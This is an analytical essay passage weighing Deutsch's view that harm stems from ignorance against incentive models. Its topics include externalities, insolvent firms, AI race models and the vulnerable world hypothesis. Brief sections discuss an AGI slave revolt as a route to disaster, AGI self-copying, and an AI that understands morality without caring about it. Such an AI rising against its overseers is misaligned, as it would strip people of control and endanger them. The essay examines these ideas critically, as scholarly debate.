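Deutsch closes the gap by counting moral knowledge as knowledge. He believes that right and wrong are objective, and that people can make progress in understanding them as they do in physics. On this view, the factory owner is mistaken about what he ought to do, much as an engineer can be mistaken about metal. Popper, in his 1956 lecture, blamed more deaths on stupidity than on wickedness, but Deutsch treats wickedness itself as a kind of ignorance.

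Deutsch's idea of knowledge also includes knowing how to build institutions. He told Patel that the American system of checks and balances spreads responsibility so widely that nobody is ever to blame, while the British system concentrates blame on the government. Deutsch sees this as a difference in political knowledge, because people had to work out which arrangement makes rulers answer for their mistakes, though an economist would call it a difference in incentives. He also told the science writer John Horgan, in Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that war is an evil, that all evils are due to lack of knowledge, and that nations could therefore end war.

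When Deutsch says that ignorance caused a harm, he means that somebody, not necessarily the wrongdoer, could have prevented it with better ideas. He retells a story about a prisoner whom a tyrannical king has condemned to death. The prisoner wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's favourite horse to talk. In that year he might think of a way to escape, a convincing conjuring trick, or an argument that persuades the king to repeal the law. The right idea could save him even if the king stayed as cruel as ever.

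### Socrates and weakness of will

The idea that wrongdoing is a form of ignorance goes back to Socrates. In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, he asks whether someone can know which of two acts is better and still do the worse one. Most people think this happens all the time, and say that pleasure overcame the person. Socrates answers that these same people, when pressed, can't name anything that makes an act good except the pleasure it brings or the pain it prevents in the long run. If so, a person "overcome" by pleasure has chosen a smaller good over a larger one, which nobody would do after measuring the two correctly. People measure wrongly because near pleasures look larger than distant ones, as near objects do. Socrates concludes that the cure is a skill of measurement, which is a kind of knowledge.

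The usual objection is weakness of will, which the Greeks called *akrasia*. Aristotle complained in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Socrates' view plainly contradicts what we see. A smoker may sincerely believe that he should stop and still light another cigarette. A defender of Socrates can reply that the smoker judged the cigarette to be worth it at that moment, and sometimes this is probably true. But if lighting the cigarette is the only evidence for that judgement, no behaviour could count against Socrates. Some smokers also ask a friend to hide the packet because they expect to act against their own judgement.

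Deutsch can give a different answer. He told Patel that people have several kinds of knowledge, including some they can state and some, like the rules of grammar, that they mostly follow without being able to state. All of these kinds contain errors, and they can conflict. The smoker's wish to stop and his urge to light up would then be conflicting ideas that he doesn't know how to reconcile. This describes the smoker better than Socrates does, but it also relabels poor self-control as a lack of knowledge.

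Neither answer deals well with the factory owner. The people who drink the poison live downstream, so he may have measured his own pleasures perfectly. Socrates' argument in the *Protagoras* concerns a person who trades away his own greater good, so it doesn't show that the owner is making a mistake. Deutsch needs the stronger claim that there are moral facts, that the owner has got them wrong, and that learning them would change what he does. Someone could accept that the owner is wrong about moral facts and still doubt that learning them would change his behavior.

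### Whether the claim is true by definition

A critic can say that Deutsch's claim is true only because he defines "knowledge" broadly enough to include incentives and character. Some of his defenders do define it that broadly. The Wolf Report, a newsletter, argues that when people can't get others to act on what they already know, it is because they don't know how to convince them. Someone could argue in the same way that all avoidable harm comes from poor incentives, because a large enough prize would probably have led somebody to discover the missing fact or persuade the reluctant official. If both claims are true only because their terms are defined so broadly, neither helps anyone decide what to do.

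*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay by a sympathetic critic, gives the best reply. It grants that "problems may be solved if we know how" sounds like a tautology, but argues that Deutsch is really denying that any barrier stops people from finding out how. Deutsch himself says the principle would be empty if there were fundamental limits on creating knowledge, and false if there were no objective progress in fields such as morality. Many philosophers think there are no objective moral truths to make progress towards, so he has taken a real risk of being wrong.

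So the claim has content as a claim about what people could achieve. It contradicts the view that war or greed is a permanent part of human life, but an economist who wants polluters to pay can accept it, because Deutsch would count a good law on pollution as knowledge. By the narrower test for ignorance set out earlier, though, the factory owner was not ignorant, because he already knew about the filter.

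The astronomer Martin Rees accepts much of Deutsch's picture of technology but not his conclusion. In their 2015 debate, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*, Rees was optimistic about technology and pessimistic about politics. Deutsch can describe the political problem as a lack of political knowledge, and he may be right. But Rees worries about whether anyone will acquire that knowledge and use it, and describing the problem this way doesn't make that more likely.

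### A necessary condition may be the wrong thing to change

Even if Deutsch is right that better knowledge would have prevented every avoidable harm, seeking it might not be the best use of money. Suppose 200 factories on the river together do £20 million of damage a year, and every owner knows that a filter costing £50,000 a year would stop their factory's damage. A government could order them all to fit one, at a cost of £10 million a year for the filters and £2 million for inspectors. Or it could pay scientists £30 million to invent a filter so cheap that owners would fit it without being told, which would take ten years.

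Either the research or the order would work in the end. But if the government relies on research alone, the river suffers £200 million of damage during the ten years the research takes. The order costs £120 million over the same period and prevents that damage from the start. The research is worth paying for as well as the order, since a free filter would save £12 million a year afterwards.

Deutsch's best answer is that someone has to know how to write a law that works and how to catch the people who break it, and many governments don't know how. He could add that other countries can copy a discovery cheaply, while each must keep paying its own inspectors. These are good reasons to value knowledge highly, but the government in the example already knows how to write the law and may lack only the votes to pass it.

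### Knowledge that comes too late

The words "in time" matter in Deutsch's account of failure because knowledge can come too late to prevent harm. If an asteroid is an hour away and nobody has built anything that could deflect it, preventing the impact in that hour with those resources is physically impossible. People might have prevented it if they had known more sooner. Deutsch accepts that some evils cannot be overcome in the short run because of local limits on time and wealth.

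His principle would still be true if the asteroid killed everybody, because extinction would have resulted from a lack of knowledge. That makes it hard to draw comfort from the principle. "Problems are soluble" means only that a solution exists for people who find it soon enough. When a harm is irreversible, those who find the solution afterwards can do nothing for the victims.

Deutsch replies that delay also postpones useful knowledge. Eliason quotes his figure of 1 in 250,000 for the yearly chance of a devastating asteroid impact, and his point that the next such object is already on its way. A society that postpones rocketry out of caution runs that risk for longer. This is a fair point about natural dangers, which arrive whether or not people invent anything, but delay can also postpone the dangers that people create.

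### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) gives the best-known account of how discovery itself might lead to ruin. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but people cannot undo an invention once they have made it.

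Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they change how they govern themselves. At present, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, the world has no effective way to solve global coordination problems, and among billions of people there are always some who would use a terrible weapon. Bostrom calls this the "semi-anarchic default condition". To show how this condition could be fatal, he imagines that physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. In fact a bomb needs materials that are very hard to make, but this was luck, because nobody knew it before doing the physics.

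Deutsch can still say that the victims of a black ball lacked the knowledge to defend themselves. But they also died because people had learned more, so it matters a great deal which knowledge comes first. Deutsch brought up the urn when he spoke to Patel, and said he doesn't think the world is like that, because every white ball people draw reduces the number of black ones left. He didn't say why, but one discovery can protect people against another, as a vaccine can against a germ weapon. He admitted that the next ball could be black, but said that all arguments that it will be are fallacious.

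A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether each discovery makes later ones safer. If every major discovery carries a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving 100 discoveries is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is almost zero. If the first discovery carries the same 1 per cent risk but each one makes the next 5 per cent less dangerous, civilisation has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving any number of discoveries. Deutsch's picture is far more hopeful than Bostrom's, but it still leaves an 18 per cent chance of ruin in this example, nearly all of it from the first hundred discoveries. Going more slowly at the start would make sense if people could use the time to make those early discoveries safer.

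The historical evidence is mixed. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that destroying things is becoming much cheaper than building them. Patel put this objection to Deutsch and asked what happens when a new bomb costs $60,000. Deutsch answered that people have become safer throughout the history of civilisation. He said that plagues once killed a third of the population or more, and that a large asteroid that would have wiped out early humans would now just mean higher taxes. The asteroid claim seems too optimistic, since it assumes plenty of warning. Deutsch also said that a Cold War accident would have caused vast suffering without ending civilisation.

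But Deutsch has accepted part of Cowen's point elsewhere. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist that Walker published, Deutsch said that building nuclear weapons takes a much smaller share of a country's wealth than it did in 1944, and that the share will keep falling. He thought that the weapons held by "the good guys" had provided a few decades to deal with hostile states. When Horgan asked what worried him most, he named weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies. He and Bostrom therefore fear some of the same things. Deutsch expects the defenders to learn faster than the attackers, which may well be true, but it doesn't follow from his principle.

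### The case against precaution

Deutsch defines the precautionary principle as "avoiding everything not known to be safe" and calls it blind pessimism. He also rejects blind optimism, which he equates with recklessness and defines as proceeding as if one knew that bad outcomes won't happen.

Human knowledge will always have gaps and mistakes, so unforeseen problems are certain to arise. People can't prepare for each one separately, because they don't know what it will be. They can only get better at dealing with problems in general, by becoming richer and learning faster. Deutsch defines wealth as the range of physical changes people can bring about, which is why he thinks it helps against almost any problem. Slowing innovation is itself dangerous, because it leaves people poorer and more ignorant when an unforeseen problem arises.

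He then argues that precaution itself favors innovation. Past societies that failed were poor and full of misconceptions, and more innovation would have helped them. Nobody can be sure that our own society is different, so a cautious person should choose the policy that would always have helped people in the past.

Deutsch's argument works well against a rule that forbids whatever nobody has proved safe, because that rule would also forbid standing still, which nobody has proved safe either. But precautionary principles vary in strictness, and Deutsch has picked the strictest. The philosopher Rupert Read, in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, argues that precaution avoids the usual criticisms if people apply it to threats that could be indefinitely bad. Someone who agrees with Read can welcome nearly every invention and still want special care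 with a few.

Learning faster makes people safer only if society survives its mistakes. People learn by trying things, finding out what went wrong and correcting it. Engineers could correct the Comet's windows after two crashes because the crashes didn't destroy the society they worked in. Deutsch doesn't think society's survival is guaranteed. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, an interview from September 2025, he said "there is no upper limit to the size of error we can make", and that every creative society before the Enlightenment destroyed itself by impeding its own ability to solve problems. Humanity outlived those societies because there were others elsewhere. If a technology did irreversible harm everywhere at once, nobody would be left to learn from it.

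The long record of growing safety cannot settle the matter either. If an earlier mistake had killed everyone, nobody would be here to study the record, so every surviving civilisation will find that its past mistakes were survivable.

Deutsch's own figure for asteroid risk, 1 in 250,000 a year, implies a risk of about 1 in 25,000 over a ten-year wait. Suppose a new technology would remove that risk but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an equally bad disaster, which ten years of study would halve. Waiting then adds a risk of 1 in 25,000 and removes one of 1 in 2,000, so it is clearly better. If the new technology's risk were below 1 in 12,500, waiting would be worse. We can't tell from the general argument for speed which of these situations we are in.

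Deutsch would reject the 1 in 1,000. He says that Russian roulette has known outcomes with known probabilities, while the future of civilisation depends on knowledge that nobody has created yet. He complained to Walker that anyone who puts the chance of doom at even one in a million has lost the argument, because the other side will say that this is far too high and that no sacrifice is too great to avoid it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied, in *david deutsch on how to think about the future*, that people simply use probability to reason from incomplete information. Pinker pointed to research in which forecasters who put numbers on their expectations regularly beat pundits.

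Deutsch is right that a made-up probability multiplied by an infinite loss can justify anything. But his objection also applies to his own side, because if nobody can say how dangerous the next technology is, nobody can say that delay is more dangerous.

In practice, Deutsch accepts more caution than his general argument suggests. Patel asked him about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. Deutsch wouldn't stop research just because it might produce new knowledge, but he said that deciding which knowledge to seek first was a scheduling problem, and that it might be reasonable to study laboratory security before doing the experiments. When Patel asked whether the work could stop until laboratories met a certain standard, Deutsch agreed that this would be reasonable in principle, though he suspected that a general halt would be unnecessary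 and the standard badly chosen. Another reason for doubt, he later told Walker, is that the worst actors would ignore a moratorium if doing so gave them a military advantage.

Many people who support precaution want this kind of scheduling. They disagree with Deutsch about how often it should involve a pause and who should decide. The answers depend on the particular danger rather than on whether all evils come from ignorance.

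### What Deutsch says about artificial general intelligence

Deutsch sharply distinguishes existing AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can create new explanations as people do. He told Sana in 2025 that large language models were very useful and had perhaps doubled his writing speed, but that they were heading in almost the opposite direction from AGI. He saw no sign of AGI, but he would count only a theory of what general intelligence is as a sign, not a machine's performance, however good. His statement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a program might do enormous damage without anybody having a theory of how it thinks.

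He thinks the safety of existing AI is an ordinary engineering matter. He told Walker that with driverless cars, for example, the public argues about how safe they should be, and "the engineers can implement it". Downer's work on aircraft tests gives some reason to doubt that it is so simple.

Deutsch thinks an AGI would be a person with rights, and would be no more capable in principle than a human with an equally fast computer. He considers forcing it to work slavery, and he told Walker that a slave revolt was the most plausible way for AGI to bring disaster. He would raise AGIs as members of society, as people raise children. He guessed that at most about one child in 100 million becomes a serious danger.

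Pinker objected that a system's goals are separate from its intelligence. A thermostat has a goal without wanting freedom, he said, and a much cleverer machine could search for a new medicine without wanting freedom either. Deutsch replied that a creative machine can't be obedient. He argued that a machine built in 1900 to find new sources of electricity would never have invented nuclear power if it had been unable to think about uranium. Pinker accepted that such a machine would need unlimited knowledge, but not that it would need unlimited goals. Deutsch answered that it would need values it could change in order to choose between lines of research.

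If Pinker is right, a powerful machine wouldn't necessarily revolt. But Deutsch's main reassurance also becomes weaker, because a machine could then fully understand morality and not care about it. Pinker doesn't draw that conclusion. He thinks the stories in which an AI turns everyone into paperclips are preposterous, and that safety is part of what it means for a machine to work.

Joel Hellermark, who interviewed Deutsch for Sana, raised the possibility of running millions of copies of an AGI. Deutsch thought an AGI would rarely want to copy itself, since each copy would need its own computer and compete with the original for the same job. That prediction depends on society treating AGIs as he recommends. His guess about children is also about people who all differ, whereas a million copies of one program would share any moral mistake in it, just as identical aircraft share a design flaw.

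Deutsch compared AGI safety research to safety research on starships, which makes little sense while nobody knows how a starship would work. Yet he also told Walker that people about to create AGI would have to change their laws, including education laws, so that AGIs didn't become enemies of civilisation. By his own reasoning about scheduling, they would need to know which changes to make before the first AGI existed, and they may not recognise when they are about to create it.

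## How poor incentives cause harm that is already understood

Each of the 200 factory owners on the river knows that he could prevent £100,000 of damage a year with a £50,000 filter. If a tenth of the damage falls on his own land, the filter saves him £10,000 and costs him £50,000, so he does not fit it. The other £90,000 of damage is an *externality*, because it falls on other people. If he had to pay for all the damage, he would fit the filter without learning anything new.

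People can sometimes get rid of an externality by bargaining. The people downstream lose £90,000 a year, so they could pay the owner £60,000 to fit the filter, and both sides would gain. A few landowners might manage this, but thousands of households probably wouldn't, because each would rather let the others pay, and many would resent paying someone to stop poisoning them. A court can make the owner pay for the damage instead, but only if he has the money.

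### Firms that can't pay for the damage they do

Lawyers call people "judgment proof" if they can't pay what a court orders them to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) models a firm that knows the chance of an accident, how much harm it would do and how far extra care would reduce the risk, but can't lose more than it owns. A firm with $30 million therefore treats a liability of $100 million as if it were $30 million.

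Suppose such a firm runs a plant where an accident would cause $100 million of harm. Taking care would cost $0.5 million a year and cut the yearly chance of an accident from 2 to 1 per cent.

| | Without care | With care | Saving from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected payment by the firm | $0.6 million | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |

Taking care would prevent harm worth twice what the care costs, but the firm takes none because it would save less than it spent. Only a firm with more than $50 million in assets would find care worthwhile.

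This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Taking care then saves the same firm its whole expected payment of $0.6 million, so it takes care. Shavell proves that a negligence rule generally makes firms take care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. In this example, it does so for firms with more than $25 million.

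The negligence rule is less useful against plants that nobody should run at all. Suppose the plant earns $1 million a year before the costs of care and accidents. Even if run carefully, it costs $1.5 million a year, with $0.5 million for care and $1 million in expected harm, so closing it would be better. But the owner keeps it running under either rule because he still makes a profit. Under the negligence rule, he pays for care, owes no damages and keeps $0.5 million. Under strict liability, he skips the care, expects to pay $0.6 million in damages and keeps $0.4 million.

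Insurance could cover the full $100 million, but 70 per cent of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell therefore expects firms with few assets to buy too little insurance or none. A government can make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is, a fair premium falls from $2 million to $1 million when the firm takes care, which gives the firm a good reason to do so. If the insurer can't see this, the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, and a fully insured firm may be even less careful than one that could lose its assets. So even when everybody understands the danger, the firm's incentive to take care can depend on what the insurer knows about its conduct.

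Shavell considers several other remedies and finds a weakness in each. Regulators can order firms to take precautions if they know which ones are needed, but this doesn't make firms pay for the harm that remains. Requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets shuts out some that could have paid for the expected harm. Courts can make parent companies or shareholders pay, which helps if those owners have money and can control the firm. The threat of prison may deter managers who have little else to lose, but imprisonment is expensive. Shavell suggests a combination of remedies would probably work best.

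A firm can also make itself poor on purpose, for example by borrowing against its assets so that its lenders get paid before accident victims. Or it can give the dangerous work to a contractor that owns almost nothing. However, *Liability and organizational choice* argues that a nearly insolvent contractor takes such poor care that the extra accidents may cost more in liability than the arrangement saves.

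### Races in which every team understands the danger

Shavell's firm puts strangers at risk. Competitors can also push one another into running a risk that all of them would prefer to avoid. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI, though the model also fits other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage. It works like this:

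1. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety.
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The chance that the winner causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level. The losers' precautions make no difference.
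5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity*. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. For example, two teams might have enmity of 1 and µ of 2, know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and both choose complete safety. If one of them lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005, which adds 0.005 to its expected payoff. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry a 1 per cent risk of disaster, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and the loss are equal, so neither team has a reason to lower its safety.

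With five teams, cutting corners brings the same gain, but each team wins only a fifth of the time, so the extra risk lowers its expected payoff by only 0.002. Every team therefore keeps cutting corners until its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from its own carelessness.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

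| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less hostile teams are safer because they lose less when a rival wins. In every row of the table, disaster is more likely when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so disaster is likely only when the winner, and therefore every team, is weak. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader can only be as careful as its lead allows. The race is then dangerous whenever the second team is close behind, even if both are very capable.

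Some of these effects can reverse. If µ is only 0.5 and two teams have enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when all capabilities are public. Extra teams can also make a race safer if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With µ of 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five, because five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

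A LessWrong reader objected in *AI arms race* that developers have a reason to make an AI safe in some respects, because otherwise it won't work well. This is a good objection to any claim that competition always destroys safety. The model covers only precautions that slow a team down, and it doesn't show how many real precautions do. It also assumes, unrealistically, that the teams know the exact odds of disaster, but this is useful here because it rules out ignorance of the danger as a cause of the disasters in the model.

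### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the competitor with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. *Decisiveness* is its term for how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. In its formula, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 88 per cent if it is 10.

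Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners then does more to improve a state's chance of winning. States that know no one's capabilities, not even their own, are never in more danger than states that know only their own.

States that learn they are far apart in the race compete less, but states that learn they are close cut back sharply on safety. The first effect is stronger at low decisiveness, so openness about their positions makes the race safer until decisiveness gets high enough for the second to outweigh it. In a simulation with µ of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, openness began to make the race more dangerous at a decisiveness of about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that decisiveness tends to be low early in research and high near the end, so a policy of openness that helps at first may later do harm.

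They also considered races in which the loser's work can cause a disaster too. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, and its rival gets the rest. This is another externality, and it leads both states to take fewer precautions.

The historical evidence for the model is suggestive at best. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In that case, knowing more about a rival might have slowed the race. Their example of long-range missiles is less convincing. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but in 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Most of that growth came after the Americans knew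 the truth, so their earlier mistake can't explain all of it. The example also concerns how many missiles a country built, not how safely it built them.

Knowing about rivals is different from knowing how to be safe. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, research that halves how much precautions slow a team down has the same effect as doubling µ from 2 to 4. For two teams with enmity of 1, this reduces the chance of disaster from 33 to 8 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and from 42 to 23 per cent if everything is public.

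Now suppose that research makes a careless design half as dangerous but leaves precautions as burdensome as before. In the case where neither team knew any capability and both chose complete safety, lowering safety by 0.01 still brings a gain of 0.005, but the loss is now only 0.0025. Both teams therefore cut corners, and they keep gaining by doing so until they take no precautions. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 50 per cent. This is an extreme case, because the teams were exactly on the point of cutting corners before the discovery. Still, it is a reason to prefer research that makes precautions less burdensome over research that makes carelessness less dangerous.

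*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rival states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries, giving the lagging state a reason to agree not to pursue one kind of technology. This bargain can sometimes reduce the risk even if no one enforces it.

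Deutsch could reply that racing teams lack the political knowledge to cooperate. But knowing more about who is ahead and how the technology works may leave them worse off.

### Rewards and penalties in a race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, used an evolutionary model, in which companies tend to copy whichever competitors earn more. A careless company works faster than a careful one, and the winner receives a large prize. But the careless company may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. If carelessness makes a company 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large enough, the result depends on the chance of disaster:

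| Chance of disaster for a careless company | What companies come to do | What would be best for them as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cut corners | Cut corners |
| 33% to 78% | Cut corners | Be careful |
| Above 78% | Be careful | Be careful |

Han and colleagues would intervene only in the middle range. This makes sense in their model, where a disaster hurts only the careless company. If a disaster also hurt the public, cutting corners could be bad for society at risks far below 33 per cent, so a regulator who used these figures would leave many dangerous projects unregulated.

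In the model, careful companies can also slow a careless rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, though this slows them as well. If the penalty stops the rival completely, caution can spread throughout the middle range. But penalties can also hold back companies whose speed was worth the risk, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

Alternatively, careful companies can reward one another by sharing knowledge or staff. In several of the cases Han and colleagues studied, such rewards made development both faster and safer, without over-regulation. Both approaches depend on companies being able to see who has been careful. In the model they always can, but a real company may find it easy to hide the precautions it has skipped.

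### Tests on people and language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which volunteers raced each other in pairs. The main analysis included 338 of them. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. The player in front won a prize of 100, or both shared it if they were level. A player who won or tied could then lose everything. This risk rose with the number of times they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

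The payoffs show how two people can understand a risk and still both take it. Games lasted nine rounds on average. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, two players who always chose safe development could expect 59 each, while two who always chose unsafe development could expect only 6.8 each. But a player who always chose safe development against an unsafe rival could expect just 5.4, because the rival took the prize. So a player facing an unsafe rival did slightly better by choosing unsafe development too, although both would have done far better if they had agreed to develop safely.

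Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people's general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. They found no significant support for either prediction, so they looked for other patterns. When the players were level, those who had just chosen safe development had nearly twice the odds of choosing unsafe development next if their rival had just chosen it. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors.

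The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one in front was less likely to choose unsafe development, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also controlled for the player's first move. When the player in front had just made an unsafe choice and the rival a safe one, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Every volunteer had a competitor, so the experiment couldn't measure how much more careful people would be without one.

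The results also fit poorly with the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built to explain them. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reconstructed the model and found that, at its main setting, it predicted unsafe choices 98 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and about 2 per cent when it was 90 per cent, but the volunteers behaved much the same in both groups. Fernández Domingos and Han got a better fit by assuming that people behaved more randomly and that earnings had far less influence on whom they copied. Because the model fits best when earnings hardly matter, it is poor evidence that incentives drove the choices. Companies may respond more strongly to incentives, since they have years to learn what is profitable and can go bankrupt if they don't.

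Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the game. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. All of them faced the same payoffs, so payoffs alone can't explain the difference. But a language model can play the game without understanding it. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time.

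### Reputation, cautious regulators and secrets

Firms can lose more in an accident than a court can take from them. Suppose an accident would also cost Shavell's $30 million firm $25 million in future profits because customers would go elsewhere. The firm then has $55 million at stake. Taking care saves it $0.55 million a year, so spending $0.5 million on care is worthwhile even under strict liability.

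Reputation works best as a restraint when the people in danger are also the customers and can find out who was responsible. The factory's poison hurts people downstream who may never buy anything from it, so its owner has less to fear from a bad reputation. Even a firm with a lot to lose can be careless. Aloha Airlines carried its customers in badly maintained aircraft, although a crash could have ruined it. Its managers may have been saving money, but they may also have misjudged the danger, in which case making the airline pay more for accidents would not have been enough.

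Incentives can also make regulators too cautious. Suppose a new medicine would save 100 people a year but kill 20 others. If newspapers blame the regulator for the 20 deaths, and nobody blames it for the 100 deaths that happen without the medicine, officials protect themselves by banning it. As a result, 80 more people die each year. Regulators can also be too lax, as the American regulator arguably was before the Aloha accident, when it ordered inspections of only one pair of joints. Giving regulators more power doesn't fix their incentives if they answer mainly to people who notice only one of these two kinds of error.

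Hiding a danger is profitable only while other people don't know about it. Suppose a company makes heaters that sometimes catch fire, causing an average of £10 of damage per buyer, and a £2 part would prevent the fires. Buyers who knew this would pay £5 more for a safe heater, so the company would earn more by fitting the part. If only the company knows, it can save the £2 and charge as much as it would for a safe heater. The fires then result from both the buyers' ignorance and the company's incentives, and telling the buyers about the danger would probably prevent the fires.

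Telling people that a heater can start fires helps less if the fires mostly burn down the house next door. A buyer then has little reason to pay extra for a safer heater, and the neighbour doesn't get to choose which one is bought. The neighbour could use the information to sue the company or the buyer, but might recover very little if the one they sue has no money.

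## Reckless choices and chosen ignorance

Suppose one of those unsafe heaters burns down the house next door. The neighbour will want to know whether the owner realised that it might catch fire, because most people judge a risk taken knowingly more harshly than an oversight. American lawyers often draw this line with definitions from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state criminal laws. It distinguishes four states of mind:

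| State of mind | In the heater example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The owner wants to burn the house down |
| Knowledge | He doesn't want a fire but is practically certain there will be one |
| Recklessness | He knows there is a serious risk of fire and leaves the heater on anyway |
| Negligence | He hasn't noticed the risk, though he should have |

Under the Code, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". An owner who never received the maker's warning may have been careless, but he wasn't reckless, because he wasn't aware of the danger. The Code gives no figure for a "substantial" risk, so jurors have to weigh how likely the harm was and how bad it would have been. A small chance of killing a family may be substantial when the same chance of scorching a fence isn't.

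The risk must also be unjustifiable, and ignoring it must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes an example from the Code's chief drafter. A surgeon who performs an operation that will very likely kill the patient isn't reckless if he reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. The drafter admitted that no formula could settle such cases without begging the question. A jury must decide whether to condemn what the person did.

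A person can be negligent without being aware of the risk, so some lawyers think the criminal law should not punish negligence. The drafter replied that people who can go to prison for carelessness have an extra reason to think before they act. With new technologies, a law that punished only those who knew of a danger would give companies a reason not to look for one.

Someone who suspects a danger and avoids finding out is wilfully ignorant, or "wilfully blind" in legal language. Under the Code, which has no separate category for this, a person counts as knowing a fact if he is aware that it is highly probable, unless he actually believes it is false. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness also requires deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. A manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents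 without telling him about the copying. The Court treated the manufacturer as if it had known of the patent.

### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

People who agree on the size of a risk can still disagree about whether it was justified. In 1942, physicists discussing the atomic bomb at Berkeley considered whether it might burn up the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe the physics, which works like this:

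1. The explosion heats the air so much that nitrogen nuclei collide and fuse.
2. Each fusion releases energy, which heats the air around it.
3. The hot air also loses energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them.
4. If fusion adds energy faster than the X-rays carry it away, the burning spreads. Otherwise it dies out.

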